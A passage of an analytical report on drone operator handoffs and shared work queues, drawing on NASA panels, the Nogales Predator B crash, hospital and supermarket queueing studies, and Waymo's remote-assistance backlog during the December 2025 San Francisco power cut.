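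A shared queue produces far more handoffs than divided control, but it skips most of these steps. Whoever is free takes over, with only what the screen shows as a briefing. The ways deliberate handoffs fail therefore suggest what can go wrong unnoticed in a shared queue. Much of the evidence is expert opinion or comes from civilian flying, and none comes from a command post like the one in the example.

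### Finding a colleague to take it

The operator receiving a vehicle may be too busy, may not know the area or may lack the authority to control it. In May 2022, NASA discussed this and other problems of remote flying with a panel of six air traffic controllers, three commercial pilots, three remote pilots and a dispatcher. Wolter and Davikoff describe what the panel said about handoffs in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*. The panel considered scenarios in which each pilot on the ground supervised several cargo aircraft about the size of a regional turboprop. NASA had designed only two of the 25 scenarios around handoffs, but the subject came up in nearly all of them.

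The panel's conclusions are opinions rather than measurements, and its thirteen members didn't form them independently. According to NASA's full report on the panel, the controllers commented on and amended the pilots' ideas before everyone met for a final day of discussion. The panel had some military experience, since its three remote pilots had flown 6,085 hours between them, 5,800 of those on the MQ-9, a large military drone.

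The panel wanted the receiving pilot to have spare capacity and to know both the aircraft's status and the airspace around it. To make such pilots easier to find, it suggested seating pilots in "pods" that each cover one region, so that everyone in a pod would already know the local weather and traffic. The panel showed little support for keeping pilots on standby to receive aircraft, because it thought this a poor use of people.

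Regional groups have a weakness in battle that the panel had no reason to consider, because it was thinking about cargo flights. If an enemy jams a whole valley, everyone who knows the valley becomes busy at once. An overloaded operator then has to hand a vehicle either to a busy colleague or to one who doesn't know the area.

The panel imagined software that would track each pilot's workload and list the best candidates to take over an aircraft when someone needed to give it up. A candidate could look at the flight before accepting or refusing it. Being able to refuse protects the receiver, but the sender keeps the aircraft while candidates decide, so an operator in the command post would need a time limit after which the offer goes to the next person.

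Whether operators would rely on such a tool is a separate question. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked ten people with drone experience how they would divide work between themselves and automation. They watched videos of 6 or 12 drones delivering packages. They rated who should do the work and who should assign it for each of five stages of the job, on a scale from 0 (only a person) to 100 (only automation).

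On average, participants leaned towards automation, with a rating of 72 for six drones and 77 for twelve. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how demanding they found the work (p = 0.061). One participant thought six drones were already a lot and put the limit at four. Trust in automation predicted participants' preferences for the three stages after take-off, when a mistake matters more, but how demanding they found the work did not predict their preferences at any stage.

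These results are weak evidence. The participants watched the drones instead of controlling them, and the tests on trust treated each person's two sets of ratings as coming from different people, which tends to make p-values too low. Zhang and colleagues also asked about sharing work with automation, not with a colleague. If the finding about trust holds, a tool that picks the receiver will do little good, even for busy operators, until they trust its suggestions.

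### Keeping the vehicle in trouble or passing it on

Most of the panel's pilots would keep an aircraft that was in trouble and pass on the normal ones. They reasoned that a colleague would need longer to understand the abnormal flight, and time is short when the handoff is unplanned. They made an exception for busy airspace. A pilot with one normal aircraft on approach to a major airport and another in trouble on a quiet route might do better to keep the normal one, because the approach needs constant attention and is also hard to explain.

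Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center take the opposite approach. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) describes their plan for flights with several aircraft, in which an operator hands off an "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it. The researchers also consider how quickly somebody can deal with the problem and whether it needs sustained attention.

Whether an operator should hand over the drone in trouble or some of her normal ones depends on how many normal ones she would have to give up. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to explain a normal drone and 90 seconds to explain one in trouble. If she can cope after giving up three normal drones, explaining them takes 45 seconds, half as long as explaining the troubled one. If she would have to give up all seven, explaining them takes 105 seconds, so passing on the troubled drone is quicker. A misunderstanding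 is also less serious with a normal drone, because a colleague who misses something about a routine search will probably have time to find out.

For referrals, the panel's preference suggests that an operator who has already watched the video of a possible launcher should normally finish that case and hand over drones that have no open flag.

### When a handoff saves time

In the running example, each drone takes up 10% of an operator's time. If she spends a minute explaining a drone to a colleague, she needs ten minutes without it to save as much time as she spent. The team never recovers that minute, because the new operator also has to listen to the explanation and then give the drone at least as much attention as she did. A handoff can still shorten waits by moving work to somebody with time to spare, but only if the imbalance in workload lasts long enough.

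During a peak of two or three minutes, passing individual flags to a colleague is therefore better than handing over whole drones. The panel similarly suggested that another pilot temporarily take over some of the most demanding tasks while the original pilot kept the aircraft. It also wanted dispatchers to warn pilots about approaching weather or traffic, so that pilots could hand over aircraft before becoming overloaded. In a command post, a warning that a unit is about to attack could serve the same purpose.

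People seem to hand off more vehicles when they are busier and when the process is easier. In a 2022 NASA study, *Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications*, Chandarana, Sadler and colleagues let participants temporarily pass vehicles to each other when contingencies (unexpected problems) arose. Participants used either a manual method or a tool that made it easy to select and group several vehicles, whether or not they had problems. The researchers also varied the number of contingencies to change the workload.

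Participants made more handoffs when there were more contingencies and when they had the tool. They also felt more comfortable with the tool and able to take longer over each problem. They completed their secondary tasks even during contingencies.

Each handoff gives somebody a new vehicle to understand, so more handoffs are not necessarily better. Feeling able to take longer is good when an aircraft has a failing engine and a hasty decision could be fatal, but it could be harmful when a launcher may drive away. The most useful result for a command post is that a small interface change altered how often people shared their work. If a commander tells operators to help each other but gives them a clumsy tool, they may rarely do so.

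A later military study is consistent with that reading. Oldham, Ruff and colleagues (2024), in *Interface Design to Support Transfer of Tactical Control (ToTC) in Distributed Teams*, tested three displays for requesting and transferring vehicles between teams in different places. Eleven participants with experience with MQ-9 crews or battle management had to defend a simulated base with too few vehicles. They completed just over half of their tasks and made few requests for vehicles. Those who made requests thought that the displays improved the team's awareness, but that the process needed to be simpler if requests were to become frequent.

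Participants in Oldham and colleagues' study may have made few requests because asking took effort, or because they assumed nobody had a vehicle to spare. If the second explanation is right, a simpler request button would change little, but a display of idle vehicles might help a good deal.

### Passing on what the operator knows

The handover briefing can be incomplete, out of date or too long for the time available. Air Force crews routinely hand over drones at shift changes, because some drones stay in the air for more than 20 hours. *Streamlining the Change-Over Protocol for the RPA Mission Intelligence Coordinator* (Machuca, 2012) studied how the coordinator, the crew member who filters and relays messages, hands over to a successor.

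The changeover has three phases. About half an hour before it is due, support staff brief the new crew on the mission, the weather and recent events. Each outgoing crew member then briefs their successor using checklists, handwritten notes and the live displays. Finally, the new crew divides up the tasks, agreeing, for example, that one person will handle all outside communication in an emergency.

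The successor decides when the second phase is complete, which prevents the outgoing person from leaving too early. This is a sensible rule for any handoff because only the receiver can tell whether they have understood, although people sometimes wrongly think they have. The outgoing person must also keep working on the mission during the briefing, so crews try not to change over during an attack or an emergency, though a command post under attack for several hours may have to.

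An earlier analysis cited by Machuca found that change-overs took up 8 to 20% of mission time when a crew had one aircraft, and projected up to 40% with four. Machuca tried to shorten change-overs by grouping information around the crew's goals, removing repetition, and moving much of the content to reports and displays that the incoming operator could read before entering the control station. In a simulation, the average change-over fell from about 33 minutes to 11.

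This result depends on experts' estimates of how long each item would take. The 500 simulated runs make the averages precise, but they can't correct a wrong estimate. Machuca also measured only the duration, not whether successors understood the situation accurately. The experts thought that only the weather was worth repeating, but repeating an item gives the listener a second chance to catch a mistake, so cutting repeats to save time may make handovers less accurate.

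Even an 11-minute briefing is long for the command post in the example, because an operator at 80% utilisation has only 12 free minutes in an hour. Surveillance drones with few controls should need less explanation than a large military aircraft, but one operator has eight drones.

The NASA panel distinguished between planned and unplanned handoffs when suggesting how to pass on context. Before a planned handoff, the receiver could watch over the sender's shoulder for a while. The panel also considered having the sender stay to watch afterwards, but did not widely agree on this because it would limit how many aircraft each pilot could supervise. For both kinds, software could fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, altitude, speed, clearances, anomalies and nearby traffic. The pilots insisted that a person should still verify every item.

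Such a checklist mostly covers perception, the first level of situation awareness. The new operator would learn from it where drone 17 is, but not that her colleague thinks the vehicle below is probably a decoy and would change her mind if the vehicle moved. The panel also proposed that pilots keep running notes on significant events, which could include more of that reasoning. Notes help only if the outgoing operator writes them before she is too overloaded to do so.

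The timing of the handoff also affects how much the outgoing operator has to explain. Controllers on the panel said they pass an aircraft to a colleague only when they are confident it will need no immediate instructions, which gives the colleague time to look at the flight. For a surveillance drone, a good time would be while it is flying between two search areas and has no flag open.

### Moving control between consoles

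The operator taking over a vehicle needs a console with the right settings as well as a briefing. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, a large drone operated by US Customs and Border Protection, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, because the receiving operator's console had the wrong settings. The drone hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains the sequence of events.

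The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. One lever had a different function on each console. On the console controlling the aircraft, its middle position shut off fuel to the engine. On the camera console, that position locked the camera's iris, so the lever usually stayed there.

During the flight, the first console froze, and the pilot switched control to the second. The checklist required him to move the second console's lever forward before the switch, to match the lever on the first. He did not consult the checklist, and the second console's lever was in the middle position, which cut off the fuel when control moved across. He told investigators that he had been in a hurry (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). The procedure also called for a qualified person at each console,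 but he made the switch without that help.

The pilot then noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The main display on the second console was not showing engine data, and the system used the same warning tone for every fault. As the drone switched to battery power, it shut down some equipment, including its satellite link. Recorded data later showed that the second console had been working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem.

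The Nogales accident involved one pilot changing consoles rather than a handoff between two people. It is still relevant here because the transfer of control failed even though the same person was operating the aircraft before and after it. Good communication between two operators would not have prevented the fuel from shutting off unless one of them had mentioned the lever.

The NTSB found several causes besides the lever. The pilot had only 27 hours of experience on that model, and the instructor required by the conditions for his flight was not in the control station. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the crash, and the staff had come to treat this as routine. The engine of a similar drone flown by the US Coast Guard had shut down in the same way in 2004, although that crew restarted it. Two events are too few to give a good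 estimate of how often such transfers go wrong, but the mistake at Nogales was not unique.

After the crash, the designers proposed blocking the transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. The NTSB had not yet been able to assess this change when it wrote its letter. A block is more reliable than a checklist when the operator is in a hurry, but it needs an override in case the first console fails completely and the software can no longer read its levers.

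Drones flown through menus have no fuel lever to leave in the wrong position, but they have settings that a new operator may not see. The NTSB describes another pilot who entered the altitude at which the Predator B should fly if it lost contact, then did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. Anyone who took over that aircraft would have inherited the mistake. Before a transfer, the command post's software should therefore show the new operator any setting that takes effect only in an emergency.

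### Confirming who has it

After the transfer, the new operator should check that the vehicle responds as intended, for example by ordering a small turn and watching for it. A "control accepted" message is not enough, since the second console at Nogales did accept control. The two operators also need to agree that the handoff has happened. If the first operator thinks the new operator has the vehicle while the new operator is still considering the offer, nobody is watching it. If both think they have it, they may give it conflicting commands.

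More people can make this worse. At the 2025 meeting that Aptima summarises, Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said that some operations had become confused when they went from one operator to two without clearly defined roles, though he gave only an anecdote and no figures. Chris Lyman of the US Army added that a military system must verify that the person taking control is entitled to it and that nobody has compromised the system. Jamming makes these checks harder when operators most need to hand off work.

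Physical control is also different from responsibility. The NASA panel discussed when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the other but could not agree. Wolter and Davikoff therefore use "remote pilot" only for the person in physical control and make no assumption about who is legally responsible. How to organise such teams in practice is also unsettled. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026), in February 2026 a NASA-sponsored working group was still recruiting people to work on task allocation and standards.

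At the 2025 meeting, Andy Lacher of NASA defined authority as the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility as the duty to carry a task through to its end, and accountability as the obligation to answer for what was done. A handoff can divide these between two operators. Suppose she orders drone 17 to make a second pass over the suspected decoy and then transfers the drone to her colleague. He now has authority over it, but he may not know that he is responsible for looking at the result, and she remains accountable for having called the vehicle a probable decoy.

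The simplest rule is that the operator handing over the drone keeps both it and its open case until the receiving operator explicitly accepts them, and both then pass together. The first operator will have to look after the drone a little longer, but it will never be without an operator. The rule would not settle the legal question, which a commander would have to answer in written orders.

### The ownership record

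To apply that rule, the team needs a record of who has each case. Clear ownership may also motivate people to work harder, but the record is useful even if it doesn't. For drone 17, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who holds the case | Operator 3, who accepted it from operator 2 |
| Since when | Flag raised at 14:02:10, accepted by operator 3 at 14:04:05 |
| What has been decided | Probable decoy: cold engine and no tracks. Second pass from the north ordered |
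| What remains open | Look at the north side at about 14:06. Treat as a launcher if it moves |

The first entry should name a person, not a console or a team, because people change seats and the members of a team can each leave a case to the others. The times help operators find cases that somebody accepted and then forgot.

The record needs to include the reason for the decision. If it contains only "probable decoy", the next operator must either trust the label or watch the whole video again. With the reason, the operator can check the one thing that might have changed. The last entry, the intended next step, is the easiest to lose because the screen shows only what the drone is doing now.

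The Air Force Research Laboratory has built a shared task list that contains much of this information. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes its use in a simulated base defence. The list showed each task's priority and whether it belonged to the operator, a teammate or both. When an operator opened a task, a window showed the message that had triggered it, the time since then and which parts were complete. Operators could also trade parts of a task with a teammate.

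Twenty-four participants used the list, half with a human teammate and half with an automated one. On average, they rated it between 4 and 4.5 out of 5 for qualities such as clear icons and clear next steps. However, they disliked having to open a task to see its progress, and they could not tell at a glance who had which tasks, because the list showed this only by the style of a circle around each icon. Frost and colleagues redesigned the list with a separate column for each owner and a progress bar under each task, but had not yet tested the new version.

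The redesigned list also has a column for shared tasks, which a command post should use with care. It would be safer to split a shared referral into parts, such as "check the video" and "order the next pass", and give each part one owner.

Keeping the record also takes time. If an operator spent three seconds typing for each 30-second referral, handling time would rise by 10%, which is the break-even point for a pair at 80% utilisation. The software should therefore fill in the names and times automatically and offer short lists of common reasons, so that operators type only in unusual cases.

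Voice recordings are less work. The NTSB recommended that Customs and Border Protection record all conversations between drone pilots and the people who support them, because investigators at Nogales could not assess several telephone calls that nobody had recorded. Recordings are useful after an accident, but an operator with 30 seconds for a referral can't search an hour of speech to learn why a colleague chose to wait.

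If jamming separates two groups of operators, their copies of the record may disagree. Each drone could store the name of the last operator who accepted it and obey only that operator until it receives a confirmed transfer. This prevents conflicting commands, but it could leave a drone assigned to an operator who can no longer reach it. The team would have to agree in advance how long the drone should wait before it accepts a new owner.

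## Field studies of shared queues in hospitals and shops

An operator who takes over an unfamiliar case needs extra time, however hard they work. A shared queue may also change how hard people work, because the waiting cases belong to nobody. Gao and colleagues assumed a slacking partner in their simulation, but other researchers have looked for this effect in hospitals, a supermarket and online experiments. None studied military operators.

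### An emergency department that gave up its shared queue

Until August 2008, patients at the emergency department of a 162-bed hospital in northern California waited in a shared queue for the next bed and physician. The department then began to assign each patient to a physician on arrival, to cope with growing numbers of patients. Hummy Song, Anita Tucker and Karen Murrell studied the effect with records from 2007 to 2010. Murrell worked at the hospital. They published their main results in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (2015), and their 2013 working paper with the same title describes the arrangement in more detail.

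In both periods, a triage nurse first judged how urgent each case was. Before the change, most patients who needed a bed in the main area went back to the waiting room until one became free. The nurse then gave the bed to the most urgent patient and chose a physician by rotation. After the change, the nurse chose the physician at triage, still by rotation, and physicians could see their own waiting patients on screen. Each physician also got six beds, two hallway stretchers and two nurses. Four physicians usually worked in the main area during the day, a team about the size of the one in the command post.

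The rotation did not depend on how busy each physician was, so the old arrangement lacked part of the benefit of sharing. The comparison may therefore be too favourable to separate queues.

### Difference-in-differences

Stays might have become shorter after August 2008 for reasons unrelated to the queue. To allow for this, Song and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that the reform covered. Their comparison group was the Rapid Care Area, the part of the same department that treated minor complaints. Physicians there still received patients only when an examination room was ready.

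Suppose the average stay fell from 240 minutes to 200 in the main area and from 100 to 98 in the Rapid Care Area. Stays are then 83.3% of their earlier length in the main area and 98% in the Rapid Care Area. Dividing 83.3% by 98% gives 85%, so the estimated effect of the reform under this method is a 15% fall.

The actual analysis did this with a regression on individual patients:

ln(stay) = β₁·after + β₂·(after × main area) + other factors

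"After" is 1 once the new system was running and 0 before, and "main area" is 1 for patients treated there. β₁ is the change in the Rapid Care Area, and β₂ is the additional change in the main area. The logarithm allows changes to be compared as percentages, which is appropriate because patients stayed 248 minutes on average in the main area and only 96 in the Rapid Care Area. The remaining factors include the area itself, the patient's age and urgency, how crowded the department was, the date and each physician's usual speed. The method assumes that, without the reform, stays in both areas would have changed by the same percentage.

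In the published version, the average stay fell by 17% relative to the comparison group and the average wait by 9%. An average patient of medium severity spent 39 fewer minutes in the department. Four of those minutes came from a shorter wait and the other 35 from faster progress after a physician had taken over the patient. Queueing theory predicts longer waits in separate queues, but waits fell here, probably because faster treatment freed beds sooner.

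The estimate was 9%, or 25 minutes, in *The Impact of Pooling on Throughput Time in Discretionary Work Settings*, a working paper from March 2013, and 10%, or 32 minutes, in the December 2013 version. The effect had the same direction in all three versions. They cover the same hospital and years, so its size seems to depend a good deal on how the researchers set up the analysis.

### Why the physicians may have worked faster

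Under the old system, when a physician discharged a patient quickly, a colleague usually treated the next patient in that bed. A slow discharge delayed the whole waiting room, but other physicians would treat most of those patients. After the change, a free bed went to the physician's own next patient, so physicians who let beds stay full delayed patients they would have to treat themselves before going home.

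One physician told Song and colleagues why they had done little to speed up turnover under the old shared queue: "I wasn't in control so I didn't do much." Song said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that physicians with their own queues began to call for test results instead of waiting for them. These physicians earned a flat rate per shift, so money does not explain the difference.

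The 2013 paper called the cause social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when several people share the work. The researchers tested this by looking at the end of the shift, when physicians received no new patients for two hours. Under the old system, a physician who slowed down just before this cutoff could leave more waiting patients to the next physician. After the change, physicians discharged 0.12 more patients an hour in the last two hours of a shift and 0.17 more in the two hours before that. The difference of 0.05 is statistically significant and fits the theory, but it amounts to one patient every ten shifts, so slowing down before the cutoff can explain only a little of the overall effect.

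Wang and Zhou go further and argue that loafing can't explain the result. The rotation gave fast and slow physicians the same number of patients, so working slowly did not spare a physician any work. They find it more plausible that physicians felt the patients were theirs and managed them more actively. The published version of the study also emphasises ownership of patients and resources. The distinction matters for a command post because operators have no beds to clear, even if they feel responsible for a flag.

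### What else could explain the change

The department introduced earlier assignment, separate beds and separate nurses at the same time. The March 2013 paper tried to separate their effects and linked longer stays both to sharing patients and to sharing beds and nurses. If separate nurses produced much of the gain, a command post could not expect the same gain from separate queues alone.

The measures of quality are crude, but they give no sign that physicians worked faster by giving patients worse care. Song and colleagues found no significant change, relative to the comparison group, in how often physicians ordered laboratory tests or X-rays or admitted patients to the hospital. Deaths in the department became less likely, and the share of patients who returned within 48 hours barely changed (2.92% before, 2.85% after).

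The Rapid Care Area is an imperfect comparison group because treatment times there rose after the reform, perhaps because managers were concentrating on the main area. That rise makes the reform look better. However, stays in the main area were still 12% shorter after the reform than before it, so the Rapid Care Area did not create the result. The effect also appeared when the researchers looked at only three months on either side of the change, a period in which unrelated events were less likely to affect the results. The researchers had no data on diagnoses and studied one reform at one hospital.

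### Other emergency departments

In the emergency department of the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, nurses used to put all charts in one rack, and physicians picked them up when they chose. This arrangement is closer to a list of open flags. In June 2012, software began to assign each patient to a physician by rotation, 60 seconds after registration. Traub, Stewart and colleagues (2015), in *Emergency Department Rotational Patient Assignment*, compared about 23,500 visits in the year before the change with 24,100 in the year after.

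The median stay fell from 232 minutes to 207, and the median time until a physician took the patient fell from 39 minutes to 22. Half as many patients left without seeing anyone. But there was no comparison group, and other conditions also improved. The department had more physician hours per patient in the second year, and median hospital bed occupancy fell from 92% to 83%. After adjustment for such differences, stays were 8% shorter overall, with no significant change for admitted patients. Part of the drop in the time to a physician may also reflect record-keeping, since physicians now had a reason to claim patients who were still in the waiting room.

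Traub and colleagues think the change worked largely because it settled who should take the next patient. Nurses liked always knowing which physician to ask. Physicians were less happy about being responsible for patients they had no room to treat, and described the system as "mercilessly fair". They could trade patients but rarely did.

The economist David Chan found the opposite in another emergency department. In *Teamwork and Moral Hazard* (2016), he compared a system in which a nurse assigned patients with one in which physicians divided them among themselves. Physicians treated patients faster when they divided the work themselves, by 11 to 15% according to his 2014 draft, *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians*. When the nurse assigned patients, physicians kept them longer if more work was coming, because a physician who looked busy was less likely to get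 the next patient. Chan calls this "foot-dragging". Physicians who worked side by side could tell who was really busy, and they used that knowledge when they divided the patients.

Chan's result is compatible with the other two. In California and Arizona, the rotation ignored how busy a physician looked, so physicians gained nothing by working slowly. In Chan's study, where a nurse assigned the cases, a physician who slowed down could avoid the next one. People seem to slow down when doing so passes the next case to someone else and nobody can tell they are doing it. Separate queues remove the first condition, and colleagues who watch each other remove the second.

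Relations between colleagues matter too. *Familiarity, Load and Patient Pick-up* uses a year of data from several emergency departments where physicians choose their patients. Physicians on duty who had worked together more were more likely to pick up waiting patients, and patients, especially severe cases, waited less. Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Lucchese (2026) compared permanent and contracted doctors in a large public hospital. The permanent doctors stayed late without pay to discharge their patients, but only when this helped other permanent staff. The contracted doctors worked 35% more slowly. A command post that fills gaps in a shared queue with operators from other units could lose some of this goodwill.

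### Supermarket cashiers

Physicians can change how they treat a patient, so a faster department does not prove that anyone was loafing before. Cashiers do simpler work and can't manage the flow of customers. Wang and Zhou studied a supermarket in Shanghai where, to save space, lines that led to one cashier alternated with lines to two. The shop assigned cashiers to tills at random. Research assistants timed 4,305 transactions from video recorded on two days in June 2014, and the researchers matched each one to the till's record of what the customer bought.

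Transactions took 80.1 seconds on average in shared lines and 76.4 in separate ones, with similar baskets. Cashiers worked faster when more people were waiting. The first waiting customer cut the transaction time by about 8% and the second by another 6.5%. Shared lines were longer, probably because customers expected them to move faster, and this made cashiers hurry. But between lines of equal length, separate lines were 10.7% faster. The net effect was a slowdown of about 7% in shared lines.

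The cashiers received a small bonus per transaction on top of a fixed salary, which should have encouraged them to take more customers from a shared line. Wang and Zhou conclude that loafing outweighed the bonus. But when a customer was waiting, they measured service time from the moment the previous customer left. The next person in a shared line then had to see which till was free and walk to it, and could hardly have unpacked any shopping there beforehand. The raw difference in service time was less than four seconds, so walking and unpacking might account for much of it even if every cashier worked equally hard.

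The same thing could happen in a command post without any loafing, because an operator with a shared queue can't look up her next flag in advance.

### An experiment that did not replicate

Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha (2018), in *Humans Are Not Machines*, removed the walking and unpacking by moving the checkout onto a screen. They ran the experiment in a university laboratory and again with online workers. Each participant was one of four cashiers, and the computer simulated the other three. To serve a customer, the participant set five sliders to the prices of five items and pressed a button. Participants practiced for two minutes and then worked for ten. Customers arrived every 5.5 seconds on average and joined either a single line or the shortest of four.

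Participants worked more slowly when customers waited in a single line. They also slowed down when they could not see how many customers were waiting, though pay that rewarded speed could reduce or reverse this second effect.

In 2023, two teams repeated the online comparison of the single line with four lines, using flat pay and visible queues. *Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"* (Long and Tong, 2023) gives the results of all three online experiments. The times are medians, in seconds per customer, from the second half of each session.

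| Online experiment | Participants | Separate queues | Shared queue | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 113 | 15.6 | 18.0 | 0.027 |
| First replication | 246 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 0.444 |
| Second replication | 252 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 0.430 |

The two replications used samples more than twice as large and did not find the original 15% slowdown. Their combined estimate of the difference is about zero, with a 95% margin of roughly 2.5 seconds either way, or 11% of the time a customer took. A 15% slowdown is therefore unlikely under these conditions, but the replications could easily have missed a 7% slowdown, the size that Wang and Zhou reported.

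The new participants also earned $3 instead of $1.25 and worked much more slowly, so longer lines built up under both arrangements. Long and Tong excluded about a fifth of those who finished the session because they had served no customers, and some of the rest may not have been paying much attention either. The original researchers would have preferred a repeat of the laboratory version, but the pandemic prevented it. Still, this was the cleanest test of whether a shared queue alone makes people slower, and the answer is now doubtful.

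### A model of servers who care about their customers

The hospital results led Song to look for the conditions under which separate queues should outperform shared ones. *Pooling Queues with Strategic Servers* (Armony, Roels and Song, 2021) presents in full the model from their 2020 article. Servers in the model choose a pace that balances effort against two separate concerns: how long their customers spend in service and how long they wait.

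For most combinations of these concerns, the arrangement made almost no difference to the total time customers spent in the system. This is probably because sharing shortens the wait, so servers have less waiting to worry about and work more slowly. For a pair of servers at 80% utilisation, taking 10% longer per case would cancel the gain.

Separate queues were clearly better only when servers cared so little about their customers that they worked slowly, which kept them busy nearly all the time, and also cared much more about customers' time in service than about their wait. The advantage grows if moving to separate queues makes servers feel responsible for more people, as it seems to have done in California.

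Operators who know that a launcher may drive away probably care a good deal about waiting flags, so the second condition is unlikely to hold in a command post. The first is harder to judge because their utilisation is high due to the number of drones, not because they chose to work slowly. If operators can vary their pace at all, the model suggests that a shared queue would do them little harm but might help less than the Erlang C formula predicts.

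Song, Armony and Roels (2024), in *Queue Configurations and Operational Performance*, then tested the psychological effects of separate and shared queues in two online experiments with health-care tasks. Participants with their own queues worked faster without any loss of quality, partly because they had a better idea of how many patients they had. Those with a shared queue were more likely to underestimate the load. A sense of ownership, however, slowed participants down, because feeling responsible for the people still waiting distracted them from the patient in front of them. When participants moved from separate queues to a shared one, they kept their speed and their awareness of the load but lost the sense of ownership.

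This complicates the explanation from California, which attributed the benefit to ownership of waiting patients. It also suggests that a display showing each operator how many flags are waiting would be a simpler remedy for a command post than separate queues. Shunko's participants also worked faster when they could see how many customers were waiting.

### From physicians to drone operators

Most of the time saved in California came from work that operators rarely do. Emergency physicians treat several patients at once, wait for test results and decide when to free a bed. An operator handles one flag at a time, in about 30 seconds. Song thinks shared queues are probably still better for work with so little discretion.

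The exception is a case that stays open for several minutes, as when the operator sends drone 17 for a second pass. She is then in much the same position as a physician who has ordered a test. Someone has to look at the result when it arrives, and an operator who considers the case hers is more likely to be ready for it. If the hospital findings carry over anywhere, they should carry over to cases like this one.

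Operators who can choose their flags may leave the difficult ones on a shared list, and the average wait might still look good. The California department used its rotation partly to stop physicians from picking easy patients. Automatic assignment prevents this kind of picking whether or not the queue is shared, so the problem isn't a reason to reject sharing itself.

Automatic assignment does not change how long an operator spends on a case. Suppose one of the five takes 45 seconds per flag instead of 30. If she had her own queue, it would grow by about 16 flags an hour, and everyone could see it. In a shared queue, the team's capacity falls from 10 flags a minute to 9.3, which is still above the 8 that arrive. Her colleagues handle more flags, the average wait for all forty drones rises from 17 seconds to roughly 30, and nothing on the screen shows that she is the cause.

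In a shared queue, one operator's delay falls on her colleagues, but this can also be a reason for sharing. If she takes 45 seconds because her flags are harder or because she is more careful, it is better for the others to absorb the work than for her drones to circle for an hour. The software can record each operator's handling times, but a supervisor would have to look at the cases to tell whether a slow operator is being careful or slacking.

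Chan, in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, found that emergency physicians accepted fewer patients near the end of a shift, and that they spent less time and used more hospital resources on those they accepted. The end of a watch may be a weak point everywhere. An operator with ten minutes left has a similar reason to leave a difficult flag for the next crew, or to settle it too quickly. High stakes do not rule out slacking, since emergency physicians also work with lives at risk. Operators in one room can watch each other, as Chan's physicians did, which should help, but those who share a list from separate sites can't.

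## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has remote staff who share work across four sites. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They also sent the remote staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars stood in traffic while they waited for an answer. Although the case is civilian, the public record is unusually detailed because state regulators, the city and a US senator questioned the company afterwards.

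### How the cars ask for help

Waymo described its remote assistance in a letter of February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, sometimes even if it could safely continue alone. The system sends the request to a free agent certified for that type of task. The agent gives advice, the software accepts or rejects it, and the agent returns to a "general pool". Agents do not steer the cars or watch particular ones. This is a shared queue, except that agents may take only the types of request they are certified for. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police.

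About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. In the command post, each operator had eight drones. The higher ratio is workable because requests are short. Waymo says agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves most requests before an agent replies. Agents also lose little familiarity with individual cars by sharing a queue, since none of them follows a car from one request to the next.

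Delays mattered more for requests at dark traffic lights. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises the taxi service, Waymo (2026) explains that its software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits at the junction for the reply, so cars stayed there longer when replies slowed down.

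### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The times below come from Waymo's filing and the city's reply to it, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins to recall cars because some of its own sites have lost power. City dispatchers begin to call its emergency hotline |
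| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. The city recorded trouble by 2:20, although a car blocking a fire engine may not have been waiting for an agent.

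Some cars stayed on the streets after Waymo suspended the service. A Waymo manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had not immediately cancelled trips in progress, because it wanted riders to reach their destinations (The Voice of San Francisco). Cars on their way back to a depot may also have had to cross dark junctions, which could help explain why reports peaked after 5:55.

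Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car, which add up to at least 53 hours. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. The company had at first refused to give the number, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)).

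### What the critics blamed

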